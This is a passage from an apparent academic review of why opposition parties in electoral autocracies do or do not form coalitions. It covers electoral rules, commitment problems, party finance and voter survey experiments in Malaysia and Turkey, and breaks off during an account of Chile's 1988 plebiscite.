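Researchers can't randomly assign coalitions to countries, so they need cases where something unrelated to the government's strength makes parties unite or prevents them from doing so. Election studies often compare narrow winners with narrow losers, on the assumption that they are otherwise alike. *The Global Incumbency Advantage* (Descamps, Marx and colleagues, 2026) uses this method on national elections since 1945 to estimate how much winning office helps a party keep it. The method doesn't work well for coalitions because it isolates the effect of winning, whereas the question here is whether a coalition helps the opposition win. Descamps and colleagues also found signs of manipulation in autocracies, where a government that can turn 49 percent of the vote into 51 will often be the narrow winner.

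A more promising comparison would use districts within the same national election. Suppose opposition parties agree to field one candidate in each district, but in some districts the agreement fails because an official loses the paperwork or a candidate dies after the deadline. The government is equally weak nationally in all these districts, and a researcher could match those with similar results at the previous election. If the opposition did better where the agreement held, unity would be the likely reason. This would work only if the failures were accidental. Parties often fail to agree where each thinks it can win, and a government may arrange for paperwork to be lost where it feels most threatened. The comparison would also miss any national effect of the alliance, such as persuading a minister to change sides.

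To estimate the national effect, researchers could compare elections in which the opposition's prospects looked similar before coalition talks began. They would need opinion polls and records of defections from before the talks, because an alliance may change both. In *Electoral Resistance Against Autocratization*, Panzano and Bochev take a step towards this by examining opposition alliances alongside the cohesion of the ruling side, protest and the electoral system in about 90 elections in Southeast Europe. Their method, qualitative comparative analysis, identifies combinations of conditions that accompany a government's defeat, so it is suited to testing the claim that unity works only against a weakened government. But finding an alliance and a divided ruling party in the same election does not establish which came first. To test van de Walle's sequence, a researcher would have to date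 each defection, poll and agreement, and see whether the government's position worsened further after its opponents united.

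## Why rival parties do or do not unite: electoral rules, trust and money

Opposition leaders often fail to agree on who should give way to whom, even when the government is visibly weak. Arriola's *Multiethnic Coalitions in Africa* examines 74 African presidential elections between 1985 and 2005 that the incumbent won against opposition candidates. In nine of them, the three leading challengers together had more votes than the winner, and in another 22 they came within ten percentage points of the winner. In Zambia in 2008, Rupiah Banda won with 40 percent while Michael Sata took 38 and Hakainde Hichilema 20. The same two challengers had split the vote two years earlier, so they knew what would happen if both ran again.

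Arriola counts 32 opposition coalitions in 85 contested African elections for president or prime minister from 1990 to 2005. He counts a coalition only if its partners represent more than one ethnic group or region and agree on a candidate before the first vote. These coalitions account for 15 of the period's 27 turnovers. If all 27 came in those 85 elections, coalitions won 47 percent of the time and other oppositions 23 percent, almost the same as Feldman and McCoy's figures. Both comparisons could be inflated if parties are more likely to unite when they already expect to win. The other 53 elections had no coalition. The main explanations are weak incentives, distrust and lack of money.

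### What parties gain under different electoral rules

Opposition parties have the most to gain from uniting when a presidential election has a single round, because splitting their vote can keep a government in office that most voters rejected. But such an election also gives them the least to share, since only one of them can be president. In South Korea in 1987, Roh Tae Woo, the military regime's candidate, won with 36 percent of the vote. Kim Dae Jung and Kim Young Sam together had 54 percent, but neither would withdraw in favor of the other. Gandhi's *Coordination among Opposition Parties in Authoritarian Elections* (2008) lists 21 elections from 1946 to 2002 in which the regime's candidate won less than half the vote against a divided opposition. Thirteen of them had no provision for a runoff.

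Where the law provides for a runoff, opposition leaders can put off the decision to unite. If a government has 40 percent and its challengers have 35 and 25, the stronger challenger reaches the second round without help, and wins it by 60 to 40 if the third party's voters all switch to that challenger. A challenger who expects to come second therefore has no reason to withdraw. One who expects to come third may still run, because a good result makes it possible to demand more in return for an endorsement. Moldova's President Snegur led the first round in 1996 with 38.7 percent but lost the runoff. Waiting is risky, however, against a government that can inflate its own total by a few points. Alberto Fujimori's official share in the first round in Peru in 2000 was 49.9 percent, and slightly more would have won him the presidency without a runoff.

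Gandhi's statistics modestly support this reasoning. In one version of her model, elections with a possible runoff have roughly 40 percent more opposition candidates than single-round elections. In another version, the difference is about a third, but it could be due to chance. She finds no clear effect of runoffs on the leading opposition candidate's vote share, so the extra candidates may mostly be minor ones.

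Seats in a legislature are easier to share than a presidency. Parties can divide single-member districts so that each wins something, without having to agree on a leader, but they often compete anyway. In Botswana in 2004, the ruling party won 44 of 57 seats, partly because opposition parties ran against each other in most districts. Arriola reports that joint candidates would have won the opposition 12 more seats. The ruling party would have lost its two-thirds majority but kept 32 seats and, since the assembly elects the president, the presidency. Some local politicians would have had to give up their candidacies to strengthen an opposition that would still have been out of power.

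A party with a loyal following in one region has even less reason to make a deal with other parties. In his study of Kenya, Wahman finds that the leader of an ethnic party may stay in a presidential race he has no hope of winning so that he remains the recognised representative of his group. His campaign also helps the party's candidates in its home districts. Mixed electoral systems, which combine districts with party lists, also discourage such deals. Research that Gandhi reviews finds that a party wins more list votes in districts where it runs a candidate, so withdrawing in a partner's favour would lose it list votes.

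Under list proportional representation, parties receive seats roughly in line with their votes. The two challengers with 35 and 25 percent would have about 60 of 100 seats whether they ran separately or together, and could form a government after the election. Uniting can still help very small parties. If the law sets a threshold of 5 percent, two lists with 4 percent each win nothing, but a joint list might get in.

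Poland's 2023 election fits this reasoning. The opposition's pact covered the Senate, which has 100 single-member districts, but not the lower house, which uses proportional lists. Both votes took place on the same day, so the government's weakness cannot explain the difference. The Senate's limited powers may explain part of it, since parties give up less by standing aside there. Recording only whether a coalition existed would miss this partial cooperation. Igdir's *Coordinating Against Auctocracy* proposes a graded index that includes the depth, stability and territorial scope of cooperation.

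Across many countries, electoral rules explain less than expected about whether opposition parties unite. Wahman's *Offices and policies* (2011), a study of 111 competitive authoritarian regimes, found that the rules mattered less than the opposition's prospects and its policy differences with the government. His earlier paper on 104 authoritarian elections between 1989 and 2004 found that electoral institutions had a surprisingly small effect, especially in countries with little experience of elections.

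Voters' loyalties may explain why electoral rules that penalise small parties do not always lead them to unite. The usual theory assumes that voters desert candidates who cannot win, which forces weak parties to merge or withdraw. The political scientist Gary Cox argues that a district with M seats can sustain at most M + 1 serious competitors, so a single-seat district tends towards two. This works if voters can rank parties by how closely they match their own views and switch to the next best. A voter who supports a party because its leader comes from her region, or paid for the local clinic, may have no second choice. Wahman argues that leaders with such voters need not fear losing them and can keep running without hope of winning. In Western Europe, where most parties compete on policy, Sona Golder did find more coalitions under rules that penalise small parties.

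### Promises that nobody can enforce

In a presidential election, leader A typically asks leader B to withdraw and promises a ministry in return. Such a deal is hard to agree on because B has to help A win first, and A decides afterwards whether to deliver. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Arriola describes these promises as "cheap talk", because a politician who has rallied votes for the winner cannot force the winner to keep his promise. Gandhi rejects the explanation that talks fail because a ministry is worth less than the presidency. B is still better off as a minister than in opposition, so the unequal shares alone give B no reason to refuse.

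An example shows how much trust an alliance can require. Suppose party A promises party B a ministry if their alliance wins, which happens half the time. The ministry is worth 3 to B, and B gets nothing if the alliance loses or A breaks the promise. If B stays out, the government will reward it with a favour worth 1, perhaps a contract or a minor post. If B believes A will keep the promise with probability q, joining is worth 3 × ½ × q, or 1.5q. This is more than 1 only if q is above two thirds.

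If the alliance has only a one-in-three chance of winning, joining is worth 3 × ⅓ × q, or q. Since q is a probability and cannot exceed 1, no amount of trust will make B prefer the alliance. In general, B joins if q > R ÷ (p × V), where R is the value of the government's favour, p is the alliance's chance of winning and V is the value of the promised post.

Small changes to the assumptions move this threshold considerably. The government cannot reward B if it loses office, so staying out is also risky. If the opposition would win one time in five without B, the favour is worth only 0.8 on average, and B needs to trust A with a probability of just over half. But a government that survives may punish those who joined the alliance. If punishment would reduce B's payoff by 0.5, the required trust in the original example rises from 67 to 83 percent. A could offer a better post, but that would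 also give A more to gain by breaking the promise.

B's trust in A should depend partly on the powers of the office A will take over. Gandhi distinguishes a president's legislative powers, such as a veto or control of the budget, from powers over other politicians. A president who can choose the cabinet alone, dissolve the legislature or declare a state of emergency can dismiss B at once, or even use the emergency to ban B's party. Legislative powers are less threatening because A can use them to weaken B only gradually, by winning credit with voters before the next election.

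Gandhi concludes that unity is hardest when the incumbents look ready to leave and the presidency is strong, because the parties then expect one of them to inherit its powers. This follows if betrayal would leave B worse off than before, but not from the simple calculation, in which a better chance of winning always makes the alliance more attractive. Suppose that B would gain 3 if President A kept faith and lose 3 if A turned hostile, and that B sees only a 40 percent chance of A keeping faith. An alliance victory is then worth 3 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.6 to B, or −0.6, and the likelier it is, the less B wants to help. If B puts the chance of A keeping faith above 50 percent, a likelier victory makes B more willing to help. Gandhi's prediction therefore applies only to very distrustful partners, and only if they would be safer if A won without their help than with it.

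Her statistical test does not support her theory. It covers presidential elections in non-democracies from 1946 to 2002, with 141 in the main estimate. She treats a senior ruling-party member's defection to run against the party as a sign that incumbents might yield. She measures how threatening the presidency is by its constitutional power to dissolve the legislature, on a scale from 0 to 2. She has no direct data on coalitions, so she treats a high vote share for the leading opposition candidate as a sign of coordination. In elections with a defector, each step up the dissolution scale is associated with a vote share about 6 points higher, although her theory implies that it should be lower. She still reads the result as preliminary support. The number of opposition candidates shows no effect.

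The measures also don't reliably show whether parties made an agreement. A ruling-party defector may become the leading opposition candidate and bring along many of the party's voters, which would raise the leading share even if no one withdrew. The case for the commitment problem therefore rests mainly on its logic and on events in particular countries.

Leaders have looked for ways to make their promises more believable. Before Kenya's 2002 election, according to a study by Kimuli Kasara that Gandhi discusses, the opposition parties had an understanding that they would reduce the president's powers after winning. Gandhi doubts that this solved anything, because only the winners could change the constitution, and the new president would by then have good reason to keep those powers. An agreement to share districts requires less trust, because each party wins its seats directly from the voters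 instead of relying on its allies to hand them over. But even those seats are not entirely safe if the president can dissolve the legislature at will.

### Policy differences and the need for partners

A distinctive policy agenda could help an opposition unite by making the government's favours less attractive. If a party exists mainly to get jobs and contracts for its supporters, its leader can accept a government post without offending anyone. A socialist leader who joins a free-market cabinet may lose half the party's members. If the favour were worth only 0.5 to such a leader, the trust needed in the original example would fall from 67 to 33 percent. This may be why coalitions are more common in Wahman's data when the opposition's policies differ from the government's. He distinguishes coalitions built partly on a common policy agenda from those that form mostly because victory seems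 possible.

Policy differences between opposition parties have more complicated effects. Golder found that parties in Western Europe were more likely to unite if their policies were close. Elvin Ong's 2018 dissertation, also called *Opposing Power*, reaches a different conclusion about Singapore and Malaysia. Ong distinguishes agreements not to run against each other, which prevent a split vote, from joint campaigns, which encourage each party's supporters to vote for the others' candidates.

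Ong argues that Singapore's opposition parties need only a non-competition agreement because voters see little ideological difference between them. A supporter of one will readily vote for another if it is the only alternative to the government. The parties therefore bargain over districts like "warring factions" before each election and make only feeble attempts to look united. In Malaysia, the main opposition parties have included the secular Democratic Action Party, with a largely ethnic Chinese following, and the Islamist party PAS. Withdrawing a candidate is not enough there, because voters may refuse to cross over, whether they are Chinese voters asked to support an Islamist or devout Muslims asked to support a secular party.

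Party leaders had to persuade their own supporters, and Ong studied how they did so in the Democratic Action Party's newspaper, *The Rocket*. At times the paper criticised other opposition parties and justified staying apart from them. When the parties were allied, it ran friendly interviews with politicians from partner parties and publicised the coalition's common manifesto. The more distant parties formed the more elaborate alliance because it was harder to get their voters to support one another.

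In his 2022 book, Ong put more weight on opposition leaders' beliefs that the government is vulnerable and that they need one another. If the government looks vulnerable but one leader expects to win alone, he has no reason to concede anything to the others. South Korea in 1987 fits this pattern, since each Kim could imagine winning a four-way race. In the Philippines, by contrast, Salvador Laurel led the largest opposition party but stood aside for Corazon Aquino when President Marcos called a snap election in 1985.

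Comparing Malaysia with Singapore cannot settle which of Ong's two explanations is better, because both fit. Malaysia's opposition parties were further apart ideologically, and its government was also more vulnerable. Changes within Malaysia are more informative. The secular and Islamist parties had been far apart for decades, but they began serious cooperation around the 1990 election, when Semangat '46, a party of defectors from the ruling party, led efforts to unite the opposition. Even then, the two rivals each allied with Semangat '46 instead of with each other. The split in the ruling party can explain why this arrangement appeared in 1990. Ideological distance can explain why it was so awkward, but not its timing, because that distance had not changed.

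The theory is harder to test because it depends on what leaders perceived. Inferring from an alliance that its members felt they needed each other is circular. Ong's interviews with opposition leaders in both countries help, but politicians may remember past decisions as more sensible than they were. Newspapers and party documents from before the agreement are better evidence.

Leaders also need the support of their own parties. *Pre-Electoral Coalitions in Electoral Autocracies*, which covers elections from 1970 to 2019, finds that ideologically polarised oppositions can reach agreement only if each party is internally cohesive. Potential partners cannot rely on the promises of a divided party's leader, just as they cannot rely on those of a powerful president. The paper's main case is Turkey, where opposition parties allied in 2018 without agreeing on a presidential candidate but chose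 a joint one in 2023. Beardsworth, in *Opposition Coalitions*, also calls for closer study of the parties themselves, and finds that African opposition coalitions remain poorly understood.

### Who can afford a coalition

Ethnic politics makes trust between opposition politicians harder to build. A politician who represents one group usually has rivals within it who can accuse him of selling out if he endorses a candidate from another group, so he needs a visible benefit in return. Incumbents can offer him state money and jobs, but an opposition leader can offer only promises or private funds. Arriola (2013), in *Capital and Opposition in Africa*, argues that the supply of private funds therefore largely determines whether opposition leaders can form coalitions across ethnic lines.

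In poor countries, business is the largest potential source of money for the opposition. But firms need loans, and where the government controls the banks, it can cut off credit to anyone who funds its opponents. Business owners then support the government or stay out of politics. Once financial reforms create more private banks and reduce the government's control over lending, business owners can give to several politicians without fearing for their companies. An opposition leader with access to such donors can pay for endorsements, as the incumbent does.

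Money paid before an election makes trust less important. Suppose A gives B an advance worth 0.5, which B keeps whatever happens. The ministry is still worth 3 and the government's favour 1.

| Alliance's chance of winning | Trust B needs without an advance | Trust B needs with an advance worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One in four | No amount is enough | 67% |
| One in three | No amount is enough | 50% |
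| One in two | 67% | 33% |
| Two in three | 50% | 25% |

With an advance, B might join an alliance that has only a one in four chance of winning. The risk now falls partly on A, since B could take the money and still run for office. A can reduce this risk by paying only for a public endorsement, which B would find embarrassing to withdraw.

Mwai Kibaki used this method in Kenya. Arriola describes him as an unlikely candidate to unite the opposition. Activists mocked him as a reluctant reformer, rivals accused him of favouring his own ethnic group, and he had lost two presidential elections. But his advisers included prominent businessmen and former directors of state companies, who raised money from other Kenyan businesses. The campaign used this money to obtain endorsements from politicians of the country's major ethnic groups, starting with local figures and working up to national ones.

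In Good Authority's *Financing Africa's democratic opposition*, Arriola contrasts Kenya with Cameroon, which has much in common with it but whose opposition has consistently split along ethnic and regional lines. President Paul Biya won Cameroon's 1992 election with 40 percent of the vote against five opposition candidates. Both countries chose their presidents in a single round that year, so the absence of a runoff cannot explain why only Kenya's opposition later united. Arriola's explanation is that Kenya liberalised finance enough for business to support the opposition.

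*Multiethnic Opposition Coalitions in African Elections* (Arriola 2012) tests whether three indicators predict coalitions in African elections from 1990 to 2005: the number of commercial banks, the supply of credit to private borrowers, and how long the head of the chamber of commerce had held the post. Coalitions were significantly more likely where there were more banks and more private credit. These financial indicators predicted coalitions more consistently than electoral rules or ethnic divisions did.

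This is good evidence that finance and coalitions go together, but it does not follow donations from businesses to coalitions. There are no reliable records of business donations, so Arriola infers from the number of banks that business owners felt free to donate. A government short of money may accept financial reforms because foreign lenders demand them. The same crisis could make the government look beatable and give its opponents a reason to unite. Liberalisation would then partly be a sign of the weakness that van de Walle's tipping game starts from. Businesses may also prefer to fund candidates who already look likely to win.

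Kenneth Greene's *Why Dominant Parties Lose* (2007) is also about money, mainly the government's. A ruling party that can draw on state companies and a large public payroll outspends its rivals and deters people from joining them. The people who join anyway tend to hold strong views, so opposition parties become too extreme for the average voter and too far apart to unite easily. Of Mexico's two main opposition parties, one stood to the right of the PRI and the other to its left. Greene attributes the PRI's decline to privatisation.

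In Greene's argument, a divided opposition can win once the government's money runs low, as Vicente Fox did in 2000 when he defeated the PRI without the main left-wing party. In Arriola's account, the opposition has to acquire money of its own to assemble a winning coalition, as Kibaki did. Both changes can happen at once, as when the sale of a state bank leaves the government with fewer favours to distribute and frees the bank's borrowers to support the government's rivals. In the worked example, cutting the government's favour by 0.5 has the same effect on B as an advance of 0.5. A correlation between liberalised finance and coalitions therefore fits either explanation. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know whether endorsements followed payments from the opposition or a fall in what the government could offer.

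### Learning from repeated elections

In the 1960s, the political scientist David Apter predicted that African oppositions would learn to coordinate if elections continued, though he knew the first attempts had gone badly. Arriola recounts that in Ghana before independence, one leader refused to dissolve his party into a united front in 1952, and in 1954 the opposition parties negotiated a common platform but never signed it. Most African governments soon eliminated or absorbed their legal opponents, so few oppositions had the chance to learn.

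Ajwang and Lugano (2025), in *From political novices to strategists*, revive the idea for the multiparty elections held since the 1990s. They argue that elections show how much support each leader has. This shortens disputes over who should head a coalition, because the strongest leader can point to public results. Parties also learn from repeated campaigns how to negotiate and how to mobilise voters outside their own ethnic group.

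Kenya's election results may have helped opposition leaders decide whom to unite behind. In 1992 the three main opposition candidates won 26, 20 and 18 percent, so each could plausibly claim to be the best challenger. In 1997 Kibaki won 31 percent and the next candidate 11, which left little doubt about who was strongest. He led the coalition that won in 2002. But by then the president was also retiring, the ruling party had split, and Kibaki had money. Ajwang and Lugano use historical comparison, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of what leaders learned from the effects of other changes over the same decade.

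In other countries, repeated elections have not led the opposition to unite. Botswana has held multiparty elections since 1966, and its opposition was still splitting the vote in 2004. Arriola points out that the same African politicians often face the same incumbent several times and still fail to unite, even though earlier results have shown how strong each of them is. Clear results may discourage an alliance by convincing the leading challenger that he can win alone. In Zambia, Sata's lead over Hichilema grew from 4 points in 2006 to 18 in 2008. Their parties later made a pact, but it collapsed before the 2011 election, and Sata won without it.

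## Will voters follow their leaders into an alliance? Survey experiments and interviews

Party leaders who agree to form an alliance still have to persuade their voters to support it. Some opposition supporters would have to vote for a joint candidate from a party they have distrusted for years, and they can stay at home or vote for the government instead. Adding up the parties' previous vote shares shows only what the alliance would win if all of their voters supported it.

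In the earlier example, the ruling party has 40 percent of the vote and its two rivals have 35 and 25. An alliance of the rivals loses its lead if two in five of the smaller rival's voters switch to the government, or if four in five stay at home.

Gandhi and Ong (2019) argue in *Committed or Conditional Democrats?* that two things make voters desert an alliance: the prospect that their least preferred partner will control the new government, and the presence of a party outside the alliance that is closer to their own views. To illustrate both with an invented example, suppose the government stands at 0 on a policy scale, opposition party A at 2 and its ally D at 10, and that the prime minister's party decides policy. A supporter of A whose local alliance candidate comes from D would get a policy 8 points from her own views if D led the new government, but only 2 points away if the current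 government survived. She will vote for the alliance only if a change of government, plus any ministries for A, is worth more than 6 points to her.

A supporter of D who has to vote for A has an easier choice. A's policy is 8 points from his views and the government's is 10, so he prefers the alliance even if he doesn't care about changing the government. A government can therefore gain from having a policy close to one partner's, even if it is far from the other's.

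### A Malaysian experiment on who would govern

Before Malaysia's 2018 election, the four-party opposition coalition Pakatan Harapan included two parties that disagreed about special privileges for Malays. The Democratic Action Party (DAP), whose supporters were mostly Chinese and Indian, opposed them. Bersatu, which former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad had founded after breaking with the ruling party, defended them and reserved full membership for Malays and other indigenous groups. Bersatu's supporters could easily return to the ruling party or vote for PAS, an Islamist party outside the coalition. DAP supporters had no obvious alternative, since most non-Malay voters had already abandoned the government.

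Gandhi and Ong commissioned a telephone survey in August and September 2017. They analysed the answers of 2,195 opposition supporters, of whom 1,277 favoured a coalition party and 918 favoured PAS. They all first heard that the government would certainly win if the four parties ran separately, then said how likely they were to vote for coalition candidates. Over 90 percent of the coalition parties' supporters said they were likely to.

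After some questions about their background, respondents heard one of three randomly assigned messages and answered again. The control group heard that the coalition might win enough seats to form the next government. The second group also heard that the DAP would have the most seats in the coalition, so its leader would be prime minister. The third heard the same about Bersatu.

| Supporters of | Party they heard would lead | People | Change in share likely to vote for the coalition |
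|---|---|---|---|
| Bersatu | DAP | 76 | Down 32 points |
| Bersatu | None named | 114 | Up 11 points |
| DAP | Bersatu | 162 | No change |
| DAP | None named | 136 | Up 6 points |

Among the 76 Bersatu supporters who heard that the DAP would lead, the share likely to vote for the coalition fell from 92 percent to about 60 percent. Compared with Bersatu supporters in the control group, the message lowered support by roughly 40 points. It lowered support by about 10 points among supporters of the other coalition parties. The main result is the extra loss of 30 points among Bersatu supporters. Because so few of them heard the message, this estimate is imprecise, with a range of about 15 to 46 points.

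DAP supporters did not welcome a Bersatu prime minister either. Of those who heard that Bersatu would lead, 19 percent gave a less favourable answer than before, compared with 7 percent of the control group. But most of them made only a small shift, such as from "very likely" to "somewhat likely", and the coalition kept their votes.

Gandhi and Ong considered whether Bersatu supporters were simply afraid that a much larger partner would dominate their new party. If so, supporters of Amanah, another small new party, should have reacted similarly, but they barely reacted. PAS supporters reacted strongly. About 55 percent had been willing to vote for the coalition even though their party was not in it, and the DAP message reduced their support by 14 points more than it reduced support among other opposition supporters.

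Ethnic prejudice is harder to rule out, as Gandhi and Ong acknowledge. Over two-thirds of Bersatu and PAS supporters said that the DAP "does not represent majority interests", which Gandhi and Ong interpret as an objection to its policies. But the only other criticism respondents could choose was that the party lacked the skills to govern. Since Malaysia has a Malay majority, respondents who said the DAP does not represent majority interests may also have been objecting to the Chinese.

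The importance of having another party to vote for is also an inference, because the experiment varied the expected prime minister but not the choice of parties. The survey gives little support to the alternative explanation that DAP supporters stayed loyal because they cared more about removing the government, since both parties' supporters attached about the same importance to changes of government. Respondents did not say what they would do instead of voting for the coalition, so the results cannot show how many would have stayed at home and how many would have switched.

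The government's campaign soon used the prospect of a DAP-led government to try to divide opposition voters. In January 2018 the opposition coalition responded by announcing that Mahathir would be prime minister and the leader of PKR, a multi-ethnic partner, his deputy. It won that May with 113 seats, one more than it needed for a majority. Gandhi and Ong calculate that it would have lost 5 to 12 seats if 30 percent of Bersatu's voters had deserted, and conclude that the announcement was critical. Their calculation shows that desertion on that scale would have deprived the coalition of its majority, but not that it would have happened without the announcement. It also assumes that Bersatu supporters made up 24 percent of the coalition's voters in every constituency, as they did in the survey.

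### What a common manifesto tells voters

Ong had tested a more reassuring message a few months earlier, for his dissertation *Opposing Power*. He argues that voters can take a common manifesto as evidence that the parties could govern together, because they have to compromise to agree on one. In a telephone survey in March and June 2017, he asked 639 opposition supporters to imagine that the opposition would field a single candidate in each district. A randomly chosen group heard that the parties had formed a coalition and agreed on a manifesto about economic management and good governance. The rest heard that the parties still disagreed over many policies.

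Ong then asked respondents what they would do if the opposition candidate in their district came from a party other than their own. In the group that heard about disagreements, 51.4 percent would still vote for that candidate, compared with 56.5 percent of those who heard about the manifesto. After adjusting for ethnicity, income, rural residence and the date of the survey, Ong estimates the difference at 7 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to 15, so the manifesto may have had no effect. The comparison may also overstate the manifesto's effect, because some of the difference could come from reminding the other group that the parties were quarrelling.

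Only 51 percent of Ong's respondents would commit to a candidate from a different party, which is more worrying for an alliance than the small effect of the manifesto. In the later survey, nearly all the coalition's supporters said they would vote for its candidates. The samples differ, since Ong's included PAS supporters. His respondents who did not commit also include people who declined to answer. Even so, approving of an alliance in general is evidently easier than voting for a particular partner.

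Ong concludes that the signal does not work on party members, who are too committed to their own side, or on people who do not follow news about the coalition. His evidence for this is weak. The estimated effect was 4 points among members and 8 among non-members, and 6 points among people who ignored the news and 10 among those who followed it. He analysed each group separately without testing whether the effects differed between groups, and the groups are small enough that the gaps could be due to chance.

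The gap between Malay respondents and the rest was much larger, with Malays 33 points less likely to say they would vote for another opposition party's candidate. In focus groups that the polling firm Merdeka Center held in 2017, Malay voters gave Malay and minority rights 37 percent of the weight in their decision, more than any other issue, compared with 17 percent among Chinese voters and 16 percent among Indians. Ruling out a DAP prime minister directly addressed Bersatu supporters' fear of what one might do about Malay privileges, which a manifesto about good governance would not have done. Ong considered testing an agreement on cabinet posts but rejected it as "scarcely believable" because no Malaysian opposition had ever made one, yet the coalition announced its choices for prime minister and deputy less than a year later.

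### Turkish voters and the "abacus alliance"

In Turkey in 2023, six parties ranging from social democrats to Islamists backed Kemal Kılıçdaroğlu, the leader of the Republican People's Party, and lost to President Erdoğan. *How to Lose an Election to Far-Right Populists*, which draws on interviews with 16 activists and voters, calls this kind of coalition an "abacus alliance" because the parties put electoral arithmetic ahead of shared principles. According to the study, this made the alliance less political because it gave supporters little to believe in beyond removing the president.

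Interviewees also described alienation and "moral injury", the distress of acting against one's own values, after feeling forced to vote strategically. The study's other criticisms are that the opposition made Erdoğan's ideas seem normal by imitating his nationalism, and that it focused on elections and institutions at the expense of local organising.

Sixteen interviews can reveal disgust that vote totals hide. Someone who votes for a joint candidate with disgust counts the same on election day as an enthusiast, but may be less willing to campaign or to vote that way again. The interviews cannot show how common the feeling was. Even if the researchers had chosen 16 voters at random and half had described it, the true share could be anywhere from about 25 to 75 percent. People who have just lost also look for reasons, and the same alliance might have seemed clever had it won. The study claims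 that effective resistance to authoritarian governments "requires" distinct, principled identities, but it does not compare this alliance with one that had them.

A larger survey suggests that principles would not have solved the problem of whom to please. *Difficult choices* uses a panel survey, which interviews the same people repeatedly. It had 1,532 respondents in early 2023, 995 shortly before the election and 783 after it. In the second round, respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted each party's voters and how much they liked Kılıçdaroğlu and two possible alternatives, the mayors of Istanbul and Ankara. The Good Party, the alliance's second-largest member, had wanted one of the mayors to run.

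How much people liked Kılıçdaroğlu depended almost entirely on how much they trusted his own party's voters, and trust in Good Party voters did little to make up for a lack of it. People who trusted either party's voters tended to like Mansur Yavaş, the mayor of Ankara, who had started his career in a nationalist party. But people with more trust in the voters of the Kurdish-backed Peoples' Democratic Party tended to like Kılıçdaroğlu more, and this was not true of Yavaş. That party was outside the alliance, but the alliance needed its support. Average trust in its voters was only 1.9 out of 10.

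The alliance therefore had to choose between candidates who appealed to different voters. Dropping the nationalist rhetoric that the interviewees disliked might also have made it even harder for Kılıçdaroğlu to attract Good Party supporters. The panel cannot show whether Yavaş would have won, because it did not randomly assign candidates, and trust in a party's voters is only a rough measure of support for that party.

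### From survey answers to votes

People living under an electoral authoritarian regime may not tell a stranger how they vote. Ong examined a late 2014 survey in which 890 Malaysians said they had voted in the 2013 election. Only 17 percent said they had voted for the opposition alliance, which had won 51 percent of the vote. People who answer surveys may also differ from the wider population. Gandhi and Ong's pollsters called 117,632 people, and fewer than 6 percent took part and named a party they supported.

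Random assignment makes an experiment less vulnerable to these problems. If fear lowers stated support for the opposition equally in every group, the difference between the groups can still be accurate. But a message may also change what people are willing to admit. A Bersatu supporter who disliked the idea of a Chinese prime minister might have hidden this from the interviewer, making the effect look too small. Other respondents, who had answered almost the same question minutes earlier, may have guessed that the new information was supposed to change their minds. They also answered immediately, whereas a real campaign gives party leaders months to reassure people.

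*How Opposition Strategies Interact under Electoral Autocracy* (Ishikawa 2026) cites a 2022 survey, taken after the Hungarian opposition's joint list lost that year's election, in which opposition voters disliked one another's leaders more than those of the then-ruling party, Fidesz. Ishikawa treats this hostility as part of the disillusionment that followed the defeat, so it is weak evidence that hostility caused the defeat. In the same survey, 80 percent thought democratic means could no longer remove Fidesz, but the party lost the April 2026 election.

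Election results would better test whether voters follow their leaders. Researchers could compare similar neighbouring districts where the alliance fielded candidates from different partners, to see whether Bersatu's strongholds gave fewer votes to DAP candidates. But vote totals can hide large movements of voters in and out of the alliance. If two parties once won 35 and 25 percent and their joint candidate wins 55, the alliance may have lost 5 points of its old support, or lost 15 and gained 10 from new voters. Panel surveys can separate these possibilities only if people report their votes accurately. In the Turkish panel, 54 percent of the 602 people who answered said they had voted for Kılıçdaroğlu in the runoff, which he lost by about 2.3 million votes.

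## Chile 1988 and Serbia 2000: rivals who agreed on one choice

Chile's opposition avoided the argument over a joint leader that troubled the Malaysian and Turkish alliances. On 5 October 1988, voters decided only whether General Augusto Pinochet, the country's military ruler, should have another eight years as president, so his opponents just had to agree to vote "No". Serbia's opposition did need a candidate when Slobodan Milošević, the president of Yugoslavia, sought re-election on 24 September 2000, and it chose a man few voters knew. Both rulers lost, although each had outlasted earlier alliances against him.

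### Chile's opposition decides to take part

Pinochet seized power in 1973 from Salvador Allende, a Socialist whose Popular Unity government also included the Communists. The Christian Democrats, Chile's largest party, had opposed Allende, and they and the Socialists remained hostile for years after the coup. When an economic slump set off mass protests in 1983, party leaders began looking for ways to cooperate. In August 1985, with the help of Cardinal Juan Francisco Fresno, eleven groups from the centre-right to the Socialists signed a National Accord that called for civil liberties and a free presidential election.

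According to Country Studies, the US Library of Congress's series of national histories, many Chileans began to believe that Pinochet would give up power. But he refused to meet the signatories or acknowledge their document, and he and his aides spread distrust among them. The signatories had agreed on what they wanted but had no way to make him grant it, and they soon returned to their old quarrels.

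In September 1986, the Communist Party's armed wing attacked Pinochet's motorcade, killing five bodyguards but leaving him unhurt. Conservatives rallied to him, and Western governments became more cautious about supporting the opposition. The Christian Democrats and moderate Socialists distanced themselves from the Communists. This probably made it easier for the Christian Democrats to ally with the Socialists, since they could now do so without accepting the Communists.

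Pinochet's opponents had to decide whether to take part in a vote they considered illegitimate. Pinochet's 1980 constitution provided for a plebiscite in 1988 on a single candidate nominated by the military commanders. As Mellado Prado explains in *Plebiscito en Chile*, a victory would keep Pinochet in office until 1997, while a defeat would require him to hold a competitive election by the end of 1989. The junta had cancelled the electoral registers in 1973 and reopened them only in February 1987, so opponents who refused to register could not vote No.

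During 1987, leading Christian Democrats such as Patricio Aylwin concluded that their best hope was to beat the government under its own rules. Moderate Socialists persuaded doubtful left-wingers to register, and the party's radical wing eventually followed. Socialists and Christian Democrats then led volunteers who registered voters, trained poll watchers and collected the signatures that parties needed for legal recognition. The old enemies were working together before they had settled who should govern.

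In February 1988 the parties formed the Concertación de Partidos por el No (Coalition of Parties for the No), which had 16 members by October. The Communists stayed outside it. According to the Latin American Studies Association's *Plebiscito*, a report by a delegation of foreign observers, the Communists first opposed registration and then refused to call for a No vote, but gave way both times when they saw that many of their own supporters disagreed.

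### A ballot that could not split the vote

*Sentencia Plebiscito 1988* (1988), the official record of the electoral court, the Tribunal Calificador de Elecciones, lists 3,967,579 votes (54.71 percent) for No and 3,119,110 (43.01 percent) for Yes. The rest were blank or spoiled. The No side led in 11 of the 13 regions, though in one by only seven votes.

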